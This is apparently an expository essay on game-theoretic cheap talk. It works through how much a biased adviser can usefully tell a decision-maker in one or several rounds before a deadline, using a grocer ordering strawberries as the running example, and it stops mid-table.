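# Repeated consultation with a biased adviser when the decision has a deadline

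## What one message from a biased adviser can reveal

A sender–receiver game is a mathematical model of advice. The adviser (or sender) knows a fact that bears on a decision. The decision-maker (or receiver) doesn't know the fact but has to choose an action, which affects them both. The model is of interest mainly when the adviser would prefer a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the decision-maker. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) mentions two advisers in this position, a think tank that advises a lawmaker and a broker who advises an investor. In most of the theory the adviser speaks only once, but real consultations tend to go back and forth and to have a deadline.

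Suppose a grocer must order strawberries for the weekend by five o'clock on Friday, when the wholesaler stops taking orders. She could sell anywhere from zero to a hundred crates and has no idea how many. The wholesaler's sales representative knows, because he has seen the figures from every other shop in the district. He works on commission, so he wants her to order ten crates more than she can sell. He doesn't want her to order more than that, because a customer left with too much rotting fruit would go elsewhere. He rings at two minutes to five, with time to tell her only one thing.

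What he tells her is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not lower his payoff, it binds nobody, and she cannot check it before the book closes. If she ignores him, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words have no connection with the facts, she is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Cheap Talk*, a set of graduate lectures at MIT, that every cheap-talk game has one. We therefore cannot use the theory to show that advice will be informative, only to work out how informative it could be.

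### The model

The standard answer comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the version of their model that most later work uses, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sees θ and sends a message. The decision-maker hears the message and picks an action a. The two losses are

- decision-maker: (a − θ)²
- adviser: (a − θ − b)²

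where b, the bias, is the distance between the action that the adviser wants and the action that is best for the decision-maker. For the grocer, 1 stands for a hundred crates and b is 0.1. Because the losses are squares, one miss of twenty crates hurts as much as four misses of ten. Both sides know b. Nothing is hidden from the grocer except θ itself, and in equilibrium the representative never fools her on average.

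Her best order is the average of the states she still considers possible, so her expected loss is the variance that remains after the message. Without information, she orders fifty crates and expects a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 29 crates (the square root of the loss).

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) explain in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the adviser's expected loss in any equilibrium equals the grocer's plus b². Before the representative has looked at the figures, he and the grocer therefore rank all the equilibria in the same order, and both do better the more she learns. He would even welcome a device that forced him to tell the truth, since it would reduce his expected loss from 0.0933 under babbling to b², or 0.01. Without such a device, he has an incentive to misreport the figures once he has seen them.

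### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the grocer takes her adviser at his word. He sees that she will sell forty crates but wants her to order fifty, so he tells her fifty. She knows his bias and learns to subtract ten, so he tells her sixty. No discount she applies can stop this, because as long as each message identifies one state exactly, he can raise her order by ten crates by sending the message for a state ten crates higher.

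Wolitzky gives a smaller example in which the temptation to lie can be checked by hand. The state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the adviser's bias b is 3/16. If the decision-maker believed his reports, an adviser who saw state 0 and reported it would get action 0, which is 3/16 below what he wants. Claiming 1/4 would bring the action within 1/16 of it. So he would lie, and honesty is not an equilibrium. With the same four states, honesty is an equilibrium if b is below 1/8, because the smallest available lie moves the action by 1/4, which leaves it further from his target than the truth would. A finer grid of states allows smaller lies, so any fixed bias, however small, rules out honesty once the grid is fine enough.

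A vague vocabulary can keep an adviser with a small bias honest, because if the only lies he can tell are large ones, he does not want to tell them.

### How messages become intervals

Suppose the representative can say either "slow" or "brisk", and the grocer places a small order if he hears "slow" and a large order if he hears "brisk". The representative prefers whichever order is closer to θ + b, so he is indifferent between them at a single cut-off state. He says "slow" below it and "brisk" above it. The same holds for any two orders that his messages can bring about, so the states that lead to each order form an unbroken interval.

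Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the adviser in every equilibrium in effect reports only which interval contains the state. Their proof contained some mistakes, but the theorem still holds. Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a counter-example to the faulty steps and a corrected proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

The number of intervals is finite. At a cut-off state, the adviser's and the decision-maker's favourite actions must both lie between the two neighbouring orders. These favourites are b apart, so neighbouring orders differ by at least b, and only finitely many fit between 0 and 1.

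To find the lengths, write the cut-offs as θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_N = 1. On hearing that the state lies in an interval, the decision-maker picks its midpoint. The adviser at cut-off θₙ is indifferent when his favourite action, θₙ + b, lies halfway between the two neighbouring midpoints:

θₙ + b = ½ [ (θₙ₋₁ + θₙ)/2 + (θₙ + θₙ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranged, this becomes

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

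so each interval is longer than the one below it by exactly 4b. If the first has length L, then N of them together have length NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N−1)), which is NL + 2bN(N−1). This total must equal 1, and L must be positive. Hence N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N−1) < 1

The loss follows too. An interval of length ℓ contains the state with probability ℓ and leaves a variance of ℓ²/12, so the expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12. With lengths that rise in steps of 4b, the sum works out as

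loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3

The first term is the error that would remain if the N intervals were equal. The second is the error added because the bias makes them unequal.

For the grocer, b = 0.1, so two intervals pass the test (2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4) and three fail it (2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2). The cut-off is 0.3, so "slow" means fewer than thirty crates and "brisk" means thirty or more. She orders 15 crates if he says "slow" and 65 if he says "brisk". The representative has no reason to lie. If he sees 29 crates, he would like her to order 39, which is 24 away from 15 and 26 away from 65, so he says "slow". If he sees 31, he would like her to order 41, which is closer to 65, so he says "brisk". A cut-off at fifty, with orders of 25 and 75, would not hold, because on seeing 45 crates he would want her to order 55 and would say "brisk". The low interval can be more precise because bad news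 is easier to believe from an adviser who always wants a larger order.

The loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or 0.0308, against 0.0833 for babbling, so one vague message removes about 63 per cent of the loss. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) get the same figure, 37/1200, for this case in *Noisy talk*.

Other biases give the following values, all from the two formulas above.

| Bias b | Most intervals | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Loss | Typical miss (crates) |
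|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 (babbling) | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 29 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0608 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0308 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.0159 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.0033 | 6 |

In the last row, the representative wants only one crate more than the grocer does, yet the grocer's typical miss is almost six crates. Her loss from the vagueness of his message is much larger than the disagreement that causes it, which is also why letting the adviser decide is sometimes better than listening to him. With a bias of 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible. Goltsman and colleagues show that with a bias above 1/2, even a neutral mediator who hears the adviser in private cannot help.

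### How far to trust the numbers

The table assumes that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, but they may not. Whenever an equilibrium with three intervals exists, so do equilibria with two intervals and with babbling. Crawford and Sobel argued informally for the most informative one. They showed that both sides prefer it beforehand, which is a decent reason to expect it among people who have settled into a common way of talking.

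Wolitzky reports a sharper argument, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel. An adviser who always wants more should be able to convince anyone that the state is the lowest possible, so an equilibrium is suspect if he would gain by revealing this when it is true. Babbling fails this test in the grocer's case. With no strawberries to sell, the representative wants an order of 10 crates but gets 50, and would rather reveal the truth and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium passes because he gets 15, which is closer to 10 than 0 is. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion by studying learning. They assume that higher states never lead to lower messages, nor higher messages to lower actions. Under a standard regularity condition, they find that only one equilibrium survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and that players who keep adjusting their best replies to one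 another converge to it.

An adviser that learns in a cruder way may never settle on a stable code. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the rational adviser with a simple reinforcement-learning program, which records how well each message has done in each state and favours the messages with the best record. The paper proves that the intervals of Crawford and Sobel are not stable when the program is biased. In its simulations, the program lumped the high states together and nearly revealed the low ones. Its code kept shifting as it tried to pass off each low state as the next one up. Both sides did better than in the best one-message equilibrium, but the decision-maker knew the program's current code at every moment, which is unrealistic for a person taking advice by telephone. The result is a good reason not to treat 0.0308 as a floor for every kind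 of adviser, but a weaker reason to expect such good results when the decision-maker has to guess the code.

The simple formulas also don't extend far beyond evenly spread states and squared losses. Babichenko and colleagues study games with finitely many states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. They prove that even deciding whether the decision-maker can do better than under babbling is NP-hard, so probably no fast general method exists. The finding that closer interests allow more informative talk is more robust than the exact numbers, and Crawford and Sobel derive it for a wider class of preferences.

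### Three kinds of time limit

So far the representative has had time for only one message. If he had called at four o'clock, they could have talked for an hour, and a limit of one message would have been a real restriction. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) notes that a second round of messages makes informative talk possible for biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.354, compared with 1/4 for a single message. But an hour is also limited, and time can run short in ways that require different mathematics.

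With a fixed deadline, both sides know in advance how many rounds they have. The finite version of Goltsman and colleagues' negotiation model has this form. In each of T rounds, both parties send a message simultaneously, and the decision-maker acts after round T. The order book that closes at five is a fixed deadline if each exchange takes a known time. The last message has to meet the same kind of indifference condition as the single message above, applied to the states still possible by then.

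A random cut-off ends the talk after each round with a known probability. For example, the representative might be calling from a train, where any tunnel could cut the line for good. The grocer must then order based on what she has heard so far. Neither of them can count on a later round to finish an exchange they started earlier.

With no outside deadline, the grocer may order whenever she likes. But other shops are buying in the meantime, so each further round leaves her with worse fruit, and she has to decide whether the next answer is worth the wait. The messages are still cheap talk, since the loss from waiting is the same whatever the adviser tells her.

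After one message, the grocer still has a loss of 0.0308, which further talk could reduce. How much of that reduction is still possible with a deadline may well depend on whether the clock, the tunnel or the spoiling fruit ends the conversation.

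## Why a second exchange can reveal more

Suppose the representative rings at four o'clock, leaving time for more than one answer. He says that sales will be brisk, which in the one-message equilibrium means 30 crates or more, and the grocer asks how brisk. The range from 30 to 100 is wide enough to split again, so he could honestly tell her whether sales will be below or above 45. She would then order 37.5 crates if he says below and 72.5 if he says above.

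But the adviser knows the question is coming. If he sees 29 crates, he would like her to order 39. Saying "slow" gets him 15, whereas "brisk" followed by "below 45" gets him 37.5. So he says "brisk", and the first answer no longer means what it did. The same thing happens in every conversation whose course both sides can predict. If each state leads to one certain order, the adviser is in effect choosing from a menu of orders, as he does with a single message, and the orders must meet the same conditions. A follow-up question helps only if he can't be sure, when he gives his first answer, that it will be asked.

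### A coin that neither side can load

The grocer could toss a coin to decide whether to continue the conversation, but the representative would have to take her word for the result, and she would usually rather hear more. A jointly controlled lottery removes the need for trust. Each of them privately picks "red" or "black" with even odds, and they say their words at the same agreed moment. The conversation continues if the words match and stops if they differ.

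Suppose the representative tries to bias the coin by always saying "red". The grocer says "red" half the time, so their words still match half the time. More generally, if he says "red" with probability q, the chance of a match is q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½. By the same calculation, she can't change the odds if he says each word half the time. Since neither can change the odds, neither gains by picking unevenly, so it is an equilibrium for both to pick evenly.

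Other odds require more possible messages. For a 4-in-9 chance of stopping, the adviser and the decision-maker each name a number from 1 to 9, and they stop if the sum leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 3 when divided by nine. As long as one of them is equally likely to pick any of the nine numbers, all nine remainders are equally likely, whatever the other does.

The grocer and the representative have to speak at the same moment. If the grocer spoke first, the representative could choose whether to match her word. They therefore cannot run such a lottery by taking turns, unless the first speaker's word can be sealed in an envelope until the other has spoken. The grocer also has to take part, although she knows nothing about strawberry sales. Neither word depends on the sales figures, so she learns nothing from the lottery about how much to order.

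Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the device to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns. They described it in 1968, in a series of reports for the US Disarmament Agency on how to use secret information without giving it away. Its simplest use is to settle a compromise. Say the grocer and the representative must meet to hand over the crates, and each has to set out before hearing where the other has gone. The grocer's payoff comes first:

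| | He goes to the shop | He goes to the depot |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to the shop** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **She goes to the depot** | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Meeting at the shop and meeting at the depot are both equilibria, but each favours one side. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random, each going to the place they prefer with probability 3/4. They then meet with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. With a jointly controlled lottery, they go to the shop if the words match and to the depot otherwise, which raises each side's expected payoff to 4. Nobody has to enforce the result, because once each knows where the other is going, going anywhere else gives a payoff of zero.

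When one party only gives advice and the other only acts, the lottery determines how the conversation continues, since the two have no meeting place to agree on.

### Honesty under threat of silence

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, used such lotteries to improve on the single message of Crawford and Sobel, with one construction for small biases and another for larger ones. Goltsman and colleagues describe the construction for biases up to 1/8. With the grocer's b of 0.1, it works as follows.

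1. The representative says whether the figure is below 20 crates or not. At the same time, the two of them hold a lottery that stops the talk with probability 4/9.
2. If he said "below 20", she orders 10 crates, whatever the lottery decided.
3. If he said "20 or more" and the lottery stops the talk, she orders 60.
4. If he said "20 or more" and the talk goes on, he tells her whether the figure is below or above 40, and she orders 30 or 70.

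Without the lottery, the orders on offer would be 10, 30 and 70, and the scheme would fail because a representative who saw 19 crates would want an order of 29 and would claim "20 or more" to get 30. With the lottery, the same lie gets him 30 with probability 5/9 and 60 with probability 4/9. His expected squared miss is then about 428, compared with 361 if he tells the truth and gets 10. If he sees 21 crates, he wants 31, and his expected squared miss is about 374 if he tells the truth, compared with 441 if he says "below 20". The recipe sets the probability at 4/9 so that he is indifferent at exactly 20 crates.

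He stays honest because a claim of higher sales may leave the grocer with nothing else to go on. She then places an order based on the whole range from 20 to 100 crates, which is far too much for someone at the bottom of it. He must therefore make his claim before he knows the result of the lottery. If they held the lottery first and the result was to continue talking, he would lie when sales were 19 crates, as before.

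Krishna and Morgan call this equilibrium monotonic because, for any given lottery result, a higher figure never leads to a smaller order. Goltsman and colleagues count it as two rounds, since the first answer and the lottery take place in the same round. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, count three stages for Krishna and Morgan's equilibria.

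The silence after the lottery stops the talk is somewhat artificial, because it is only a few minutes past four and the line is still open. If the representative has said "20 or more", the grocer's expected loss is 0.0533. One more answer would reduce it to 0.0233, and he would gain just as much on average. The equilibrium requires both of them to treat anything he says after the lottery as babble. That is consistent, since babbling is always an equilibrium, but two people who can see what they are giving up may well relent. If he expects her to relent, he no longer fears the lottery, and his first answer loses its value. This problem would not arise if the line really went dead.

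### A ceiling on what talk can do

All this effort reduces the grocer's expected loss only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, and her typical miss from 17.6 crates to 17.3. A cleverer conversation would not help her, because Goltsman and colleagues prove that no conversation, even one through a neutral mediator, can bring the loss below b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.0300 when b is 0.1.

Their proof needs only two facts about equilibrium. The decision-maker always acts on her best estimate, and the adviser never gains by behaving as if he had seen a different state. Write y(θ) for the average action in state θ, and L₀ for the adviser's own expected loss when the state is 0. The second fact ties his losses in different states together:

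adviser's loss in state θ = L₀ − 2 ∫₀^θ (y(s) − s − b) ds

Averaged over all states, the left side is the decision-maker's loss plus b². To average the right side, we need two consequences of the first fact. Her average action is ½, and the average of action times state is 1/3 minus her loss. Putting these in gives

loss + b² = L₀ − 2 × loss + b

and therefore

loss = [b(1 − b) + L₀] / 3

Two schemes with the same bias can therefore differ only through L₀, which measures how the adviser fares when he has the worst possible news. The bound holds because L₀ is a squared distance and so cannot be negative. A scheme reaches the bound exactly when an adviser who sees state 0 gets the action he wants, b.

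The formula explains why the grocer gains so little. With one message, a representative who sees no sales at all gets an order of 15 crates but wants 10, so L₀ is 0.05², or 0.0025. More talk can reduce the loss by at most a third of this, about 0.0008. In the two-round scheme he gets exactly 10. For some biases, more talk cannot reduce the loss at all. At b = 1/8, for example, the shorter interval in the one-message equilibrium runs from 0 to 1/4, so an adviser who sees state 0 already gets his favourite action. Among biases up to 1/8, the proportional reduction is largest at b = 1/12, where it is only one twelfth of the loss after one message.

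Goltsman and colleagues show that a mediator can reach the bound for every bias up to 1/2 by adding noise. With b = 0.1, the representative tells the mediator the true figure. The mediator usually recommends 10 crates if it is below 4, 18 if it is between 4 and 32, and 66 if it is higher. About one time in 126, he ignores the report and recommends 10. Without this noise, the grocer would know that a recommendation of 10 meant a figure below 4, and she would order 2 instead. With it, a recommendation of 10 follows a higher figure often enough to make 10 her best order. A mediator who only passed on or censored reports would be useless, because the representative could do that himself.

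Plain talk over finitely many rounds reaches the same bound if b is at most 1/8, but never does if b is between 1/8 and 1/2. To reach it, state 0 must lead to action b, and Goltsman and colleagues show that the states leading to action b must then form an interval starting at 0. Since b must be the average of these states, the interval ends at 2b. An adviser who sees state 2b wants 3b but gets b, so he misses by 2b. If he pretends to have seen a higher state, at worst the decision-maker believes only that the state is above 2b and chooses the midpoint, (1 + 2b)/2, which exceeds what he wants by ½ − 2b. He therefore stays honest only if 2b is at most ½ − 2b, which means b is at most 1/8. The mediator avoids this problem by sometimes recommending b in high states too, which a face-to-face conversation cannot reproduce. Goltsman and colleagues expect the result to hold for talk of unlimited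 length, but they have no proof.

### When the adviser wants much more

Suppose now that the representative wants the grocer to order 25 more crates than she can sell, so that b is 1/4. If she has no information, she orders 50. Even if she can sell nothing, he wants her to order 25, which is as close to 50 as it is to 0. He therefore gains nothing by admitting that sales will be poor, and if she can sell any crates he would rather not admit it, so a single message can't inform her when b = 1/4.

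Krishna and Morgan's other construction makes the admission worth his while by letting him share it with the opposite extreme. Chen and colleagues describe it in terms of two cut-offs and a probability of stopping, which are linked by indifference conditions at the cut-offs. With b = 1/4, the best solution of these conditions is approximately this:

- If the figure lies between 8 and 97 crates, the representative says "ordinary". The talk ends and the grocer orders 52.
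- If the figure is below 8 or above 97, he says "extreme" without saying which. A lottery then stops the talk with a probability of about 55 per cent, and if it does, she orders 31, the average of all the extreme figures.
- If the lottery lets the talk go on, he says which extreme it is, and she orders 4 or 98.

Suppose a representative sees 5 crates and wants an order of 30. If he says "ordinary", he gets 52, a squared miss of about 500. If he says "extreme", he gets 31 if the talk stops and 4 if it continues, for an average squared miss of about 300. He accepts the risk of getting only 4 because 31 is almost exactly what he wants. He can get 31 only because representatives who see very high figures also say "extreme".

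The lottery has the opposite effect on a representative who sees 75 crates and wants 100. If the second question were certain to come, he would say "extreme" and then "high", and get 98. But he is more likely than not to end up with 31, so his expected squared miss would be about 2,640, compared with 2,270 if he says "ordinary", and he stays honest. When he sees more than 97 crates, every order he could get is far below what he wants, and the chance of 98 just outweighs the risk of 31.

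This equilibrium is not monotonic. If the talk stops, a figure of 99 crates leads to a smaller order than a figure of 50.

The condition b ≤ 1/√8 comes from the probability of stopping. Let the two extreme groups be very thin, so that the order for "ordinary" figures is close to ½ and the two separate orders are close to 0 and 1. Write c for the order when the lottery stops the talk, and λ for the probability that it does. An adviser at either end must be indifferent between "ordinary" and "extreme":

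- at the bottom: (½ − b)² = λ(c − b)² + (1 − λ)b²
- at the top: (½ + b)² = λ(1 + b − c)² + (1 − λ)b²

Solving the pair gives λ = 4b²/(1 − 4b²). With b = 0.30, λ is 0.56. As the bias grows, advisers with ordinary figures are more often tempted to say "extreme" to get the order for high figures, and only a greater risk that the talk will stop deters them. When b = 1/√8, λ reaches 1. The talk then always stops after the first message, so the second question, the only reason for anyone to say "extreme", is never asked. Chen and colleagues report the same limit for groups of any width. Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative talk when b is above 1/√8. Chen and colleagues prove that none exists among conversations in which, at every round, one of the adviser's two messages ends the talk and so does one of the lottery's two results.

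The table compares the grocer's expected loss under one message, under whichever of Krishna and Morgan's constructions applies, and under the best mediator.

| Bias b | One message | Two rounds | Best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.057 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.070 | 0.0625 |
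| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.079 | 0.0700 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 (babbling) | 0.0800 |

A second round helps most when the adviser's bias b is near 1/4, where one message does not reduce the loss and two rounds reduce it by about 16 per cent. When the two sides nearly agree, one message achieves almost as much as any amount of talk could. A grocer with a fairly honest supplier therefore loses very little if there is time for only one answer.

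In theory, private hints can replace further talk if each side receives one before the conversation and the hints are correlated with each other but unrelated to the state. Vida and Forges show that two parties with such hints can imitate essentially any mediator by plain talk, even if both have private information and both must act. Forges had shown in 1985 that a single message is enough when only the adviser has information and only the decision-maker acts. In 2012, Blume extended this result to the best mediator in Crawford and Sobel's model.

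Forges describes a small example by Salamanca. The adviser gets a hint telling him either to report the truth or to send a fixed word regardless. The decision-maker gets a hint telling her which of two actions to take if she hears that word, and one of these actions is recommended only when the adviser was told to be truthful. The adviser's expected payoff is 2.5, compared with 2 from ordinary talk, and the decision-maker also gains. The source of the hints receives no information about the state, but it has to be in place before the two talk, and both have to trust it.

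### Long conversations in general

In both of Krishna and Morgan's constructions, the adviser says something informative, a lottery determines how they proceed, and he may then say more. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, show that this pattern is general. They characterise every equilibrium payoff the two sides can reach by talking for as long as they like before acting, in any two-person game where one side is better informed.

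The main tool is a process called a dimartingale, which tracks the decision-maker's beliefs about the state and the adviser's expected payoff in each state at each point in a conversation. An informative message changes her beliefs but not his expected payoffs, because if he sometimes sends one message and sometimes another in the same state, he must be indifferent between them. A lottery leaves her beliefs unchanged but changes his expected payoffs, because it decides between two ways of continuing. Neither her beliefs nor his payoffs change on average in either kind of step, which makes the process a martingale. Every equilibrium conversation can take this form, with the two kinds of step alternating until she has nothing more to learn and acts on her beliefs.

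Hart had worked this out in 1985 for games in which the players act repeatedly instead of talking. He was answering a question that Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had left open in 1968, when they found equilibria that required two stages of signalling.

Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, extended the analysis to experts who can prove what they say, for instance by producing a document. One of their examples is small enough to follow the dimartingale step by step. There are two equally likely states, and the decision-maker has five actions. The expert's payoff comes first:

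| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 0 | 1, 10 |
| B | 3, 4 | 3, 9 |
| C | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| D | 4, 9 | 5, 4 |
| E | 2, 10 | 6, 0 |

Without proof, talk doesn't help here, however long it lasts and even with a mediator. The decision-maker chooses C and gets 7, while the expert gets nothing. If the expert can send one message with proof, there is an equilibrium in which he always reveals the state. She then gets 10, and he gets 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. He prefers this to keeping quiet, because she would choose C if he did. In the one-message equilibrium that is best for him, he sometimes withholds the proof and gets 2 in either state.

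The adviser can get 3 in either state by withholding his proof. He first makes an unproven claim about the state, which is true with probability 3/4. If he names state 2, the decision-maker assigns that state probability 3/4 and chooses B, which gives him 3 in both states. If he names state 1, they hold an even lottery. One result leads to D, which gives him 4 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. The other requires him to produce the proof, after which she chooses E in state 1, giving him 2, or A in state 2, giving him 1. His expected payoff from the lottery is therefore 3 in both states. The claim moves her probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4 and leaves his expected payoff at 3. The lottery result then changes his expected payoff while her belief stays at 3/4.

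The decision-maker gets 8.31 on average, which is more than the 7 she would get with no talk but less than the 10 she would get if the expert proved the state at once. Unlike the grocer and the representative, the expert and the decision-maker rank the equilibria differently. The longer conversation is better for him than immediate proof but worse for her, so when hard evidence exists, she has reason to ask for it straight away.

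The general theory is less useful for finding the best conversation in a particular case. It assumes finitely many states and actions, so it does not formally cover the grocer's problem, and Chen and colleagues call it "as beautiful as it is intractable" in a setting like hers. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, point out that the theory does not provide an algorithm for telling whether a mediator would improve on long talk. But they show that when the decision-maker has only two actions, such as buying or not buying, a mediator cannot give either side more than long talk can. With three actions, there are games in which a mediator helps both sides.

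Forges reports a result by Lipnowski and Ravid about advisers whose wishes do not depend on the state, such as a salesman who always wants the largest order. More rounds cannot raise the best payoff such an adviser can get, though they can sometimes help the decision-maker.

Some conversations also achieve more when no limit on the number of rounds is set in advance. Forges constructed an example in which an employer interviews a job candidate who knows which mix of tasks would suit him. Whatever his tastes, the candidate does much better in a conversation without a preset limit than in any conversation with a fixed maximum number of rounds, however large. The conversation without a preset limit still ends after finitely many rounds, but neither side can say beforehand how many it will take.

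## How much survives a known limit on the number of exchanges

Suppose the grocer and the representative know at four o'clock exactly how many rounds they have time for before the order book closes. If the representative's bias is at most 1/8, a limit of two rounds does no harm, because two rounds are enough to achieve the lowest loss possible in any conversation. For larger biases, up to 1/√8, Chen and colleagues prove that in one family of conversations every further round reduces the loss. After the second round, however, the reductions are too small for the grocer to notice.

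They call this family straight talk, because the conversation has a single thread. In each round, the adviser sends one of two messages. One ends the talk, and the other leads to a jointly controlled lottery that determines whether the talk continues to the next round. Krishna and Morgan's two-round construction for larger biases has this form. Chen and colleagues show that straight-talk equilibria exist at every length from two rounds up, and that the best equilibrium of each length is better than any shorter one.

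### A third round for the grocer

Their worked example has three rounds and a bias of 1/4, or 25 crates. It opens almost exactly like the two-round scheme for this bias, and the third step is new:

1. If the figure lies between 7.8 and 97, he says "ordinary". The talk ends and she orders 52.4.
2. Otherwise he says "extreme", and a lottery ends the talk with probability 0.54. If it does, she orders 30.2.
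3. If the talk goes on and the figure lies between 97 and 99, he says so, and she orders 98. If it doesn't, he says "still extreme", and a second lottery ends the talk with probability 0.006. She then orders 14.8.
4. If the talk survives the second lottery as well, he tells her which end the figure is at, and she orders 3.9 or 99.5.

The scheme needs the second lottery, even though the risk it adds is small. A representative who sees 99 crates wants an order of 124. If the third message were certain to come, he would hold out for 99.5 instead of accepting 98. A 0.6 per cent risk that she orders only 15 is enough to cancel the advantage of the extra one and a half crates.

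We can find the grocer's expected loss by adding up the uncertainty that each part of the conversation leaves. The ordinary figures form an interval of length 0.892, which contributes 0.892³/12, or 0.0591. The extreme figures would contribute 0.0194 if she always ordered 30.2 for them, but she does so with probability 0.54, so they contribute 0.0105. Everything that can happen after the first lottery contributes only 0.00004. The total is 0.0697, compared with 0.0833 for a single message.

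The best two-round equilibrium also has a loss of 0.0697 to four decimal places. The improvement from the third round is smaller than the error from rounding the thresholds, so we can't see it in this example.

Of the three contributions to the remaining loss, ordinary figures account for about 85 per cent, and the representative says nothing more about them after his first message. The first lottery accounts for nearly all the rest. A later message can therefore remove almost none of the loss directly, and it helps only by changing what he is willing to say at the start.

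Chen and colleagues explain the effect as a chain of changes. In the two-round version, a representative who sees 97 crates and reaches the last message can say "high" and get about 98.5. With the extra step he gets 98, so "extreme" becomes slightly less attractive to him and the upper cut-off rises. The higher cut-off raises the order for "ordinary", which makes "ordinary" less attractive to a representative with very low figures, so the lower cut-off rises too. The order that follows an admission of very low sales then moves closer to what that representative wants. The formula behind the mediator's bound implies that the grocer's loss falls exactly when a representative who sees no sales does better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation leaves out the changes in the lotteries' odds, but their proof of the improvement takes them into account.

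Longer conversations follow the same pattern. In the best equilibrium with eleven rounds at this bias, the additional cut-offs lie fairly evenly between the top of the ordinary range and 100 crates. The two sides would use nine extra rounds to divide a range about three crates wide, which the conversation rarely reaches. Because the grocer orders whole crates, in practice they would soon be unable to divide it further.

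As the number of rounds grows, the conversation increasingly resembles a game in which the representative watches a clock and decides when to stop it. He stops it at once if his figure is ordinary and never stops it if the figure is very low. If the figure is very high, he waits, and the higher it is, the longer he waits. A random draw may end the conversation at any moment, and this risk keeps him from waiting too long. Chen and colleagues find no sudden gain from removing the limit altogether, because conversations with a high enough limit come as close as we like to conversations without one.

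They also plot the size of the improvement. At every bias between 1/8 and 1/√8, the rounds after the second together reduce the loss by about 0.00003 at most. At a bias of 1/4, the grocer's typical miss is 26.4 crates after two rounds, and unlimited straight talk would reduce it by less than a hundredth of a crate.

### What the second round is worth

The second round matters more, but how much depends heavily on the bias. The table shows the reduction in loss compared with one message. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, the figures are for the best two-round equilibrium of the type Krishna and Morgan describe, which we can find by solving the indifference conditions numerically.

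| Bias b | Gain from the second round | Share of the one-message loss | Most that further talk could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.083 | 0.0023 | 8% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 3% | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.7% | 0.0005* |
| 0.20 | 0.0039 | 6% | 0.0036* |
| 0.25 | 0.0136 | 16% | 0.0072* |
| 0.30 | 0.0041 | 5% | 0.0092* |
| 0.40 | none known | – | 0.0033* |

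Only the mediation bound is known here, and the true figure for conversations with a fixed number of rounds is below it.

Any claim that two rounds are enough is weakest at the starred entries. At a bias of 1/4, some cleverer kind of talk might in principle save the grocer up to 0.0072, 240 times as much as straight talk gains after its second round. Nobody has found such a conversation or ruled it out.

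Chen and colleagues show that equilibria outside their family exist. In one, at a bias of 0.2, the first message groups the lowest figures with a large middle range, and the remaining low figures with the highest ones. Its loss is 0.067, worse than the 0.061 from a single message, so it does not beat the two-round scheme. However, this one example is little evidence about the other equilibria outside the family.

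The paper is unfinished. In the introduction, Chen and colleagues state as a result that no two-round equilibrium beats Krishna and Morgan's, but in the main text they call this a conjecture. They also conjecture that the best straight talk never subdivides the low figures, and that the best conversation with a clock is the limit of the best finite ones. All the results assume evenly spread states and squared losses. We can rely on the proof that more rounds help within the family, but the claim that they hardly matter rests on a numerical plot.

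### Outcomes that no deadline allows

In other games, a deadline is far more restrictive. Forges (1990), in *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, analysed the job interview mentioned earlier and found that some equilibrium payoffs require at least two steps of signalling, and that others are possible only if the conversation has no deadline.

A simplified picture in the style of Aumann and Hart shows how this can happen. Each step changes either the decision-maker's belief, through a message, or the adviser's expected payoff, through a lottery. Suppose a conversation can end in just four ways:

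| Ending | Belief that the state is 1 | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 |
| D | 0.4 | 4 |

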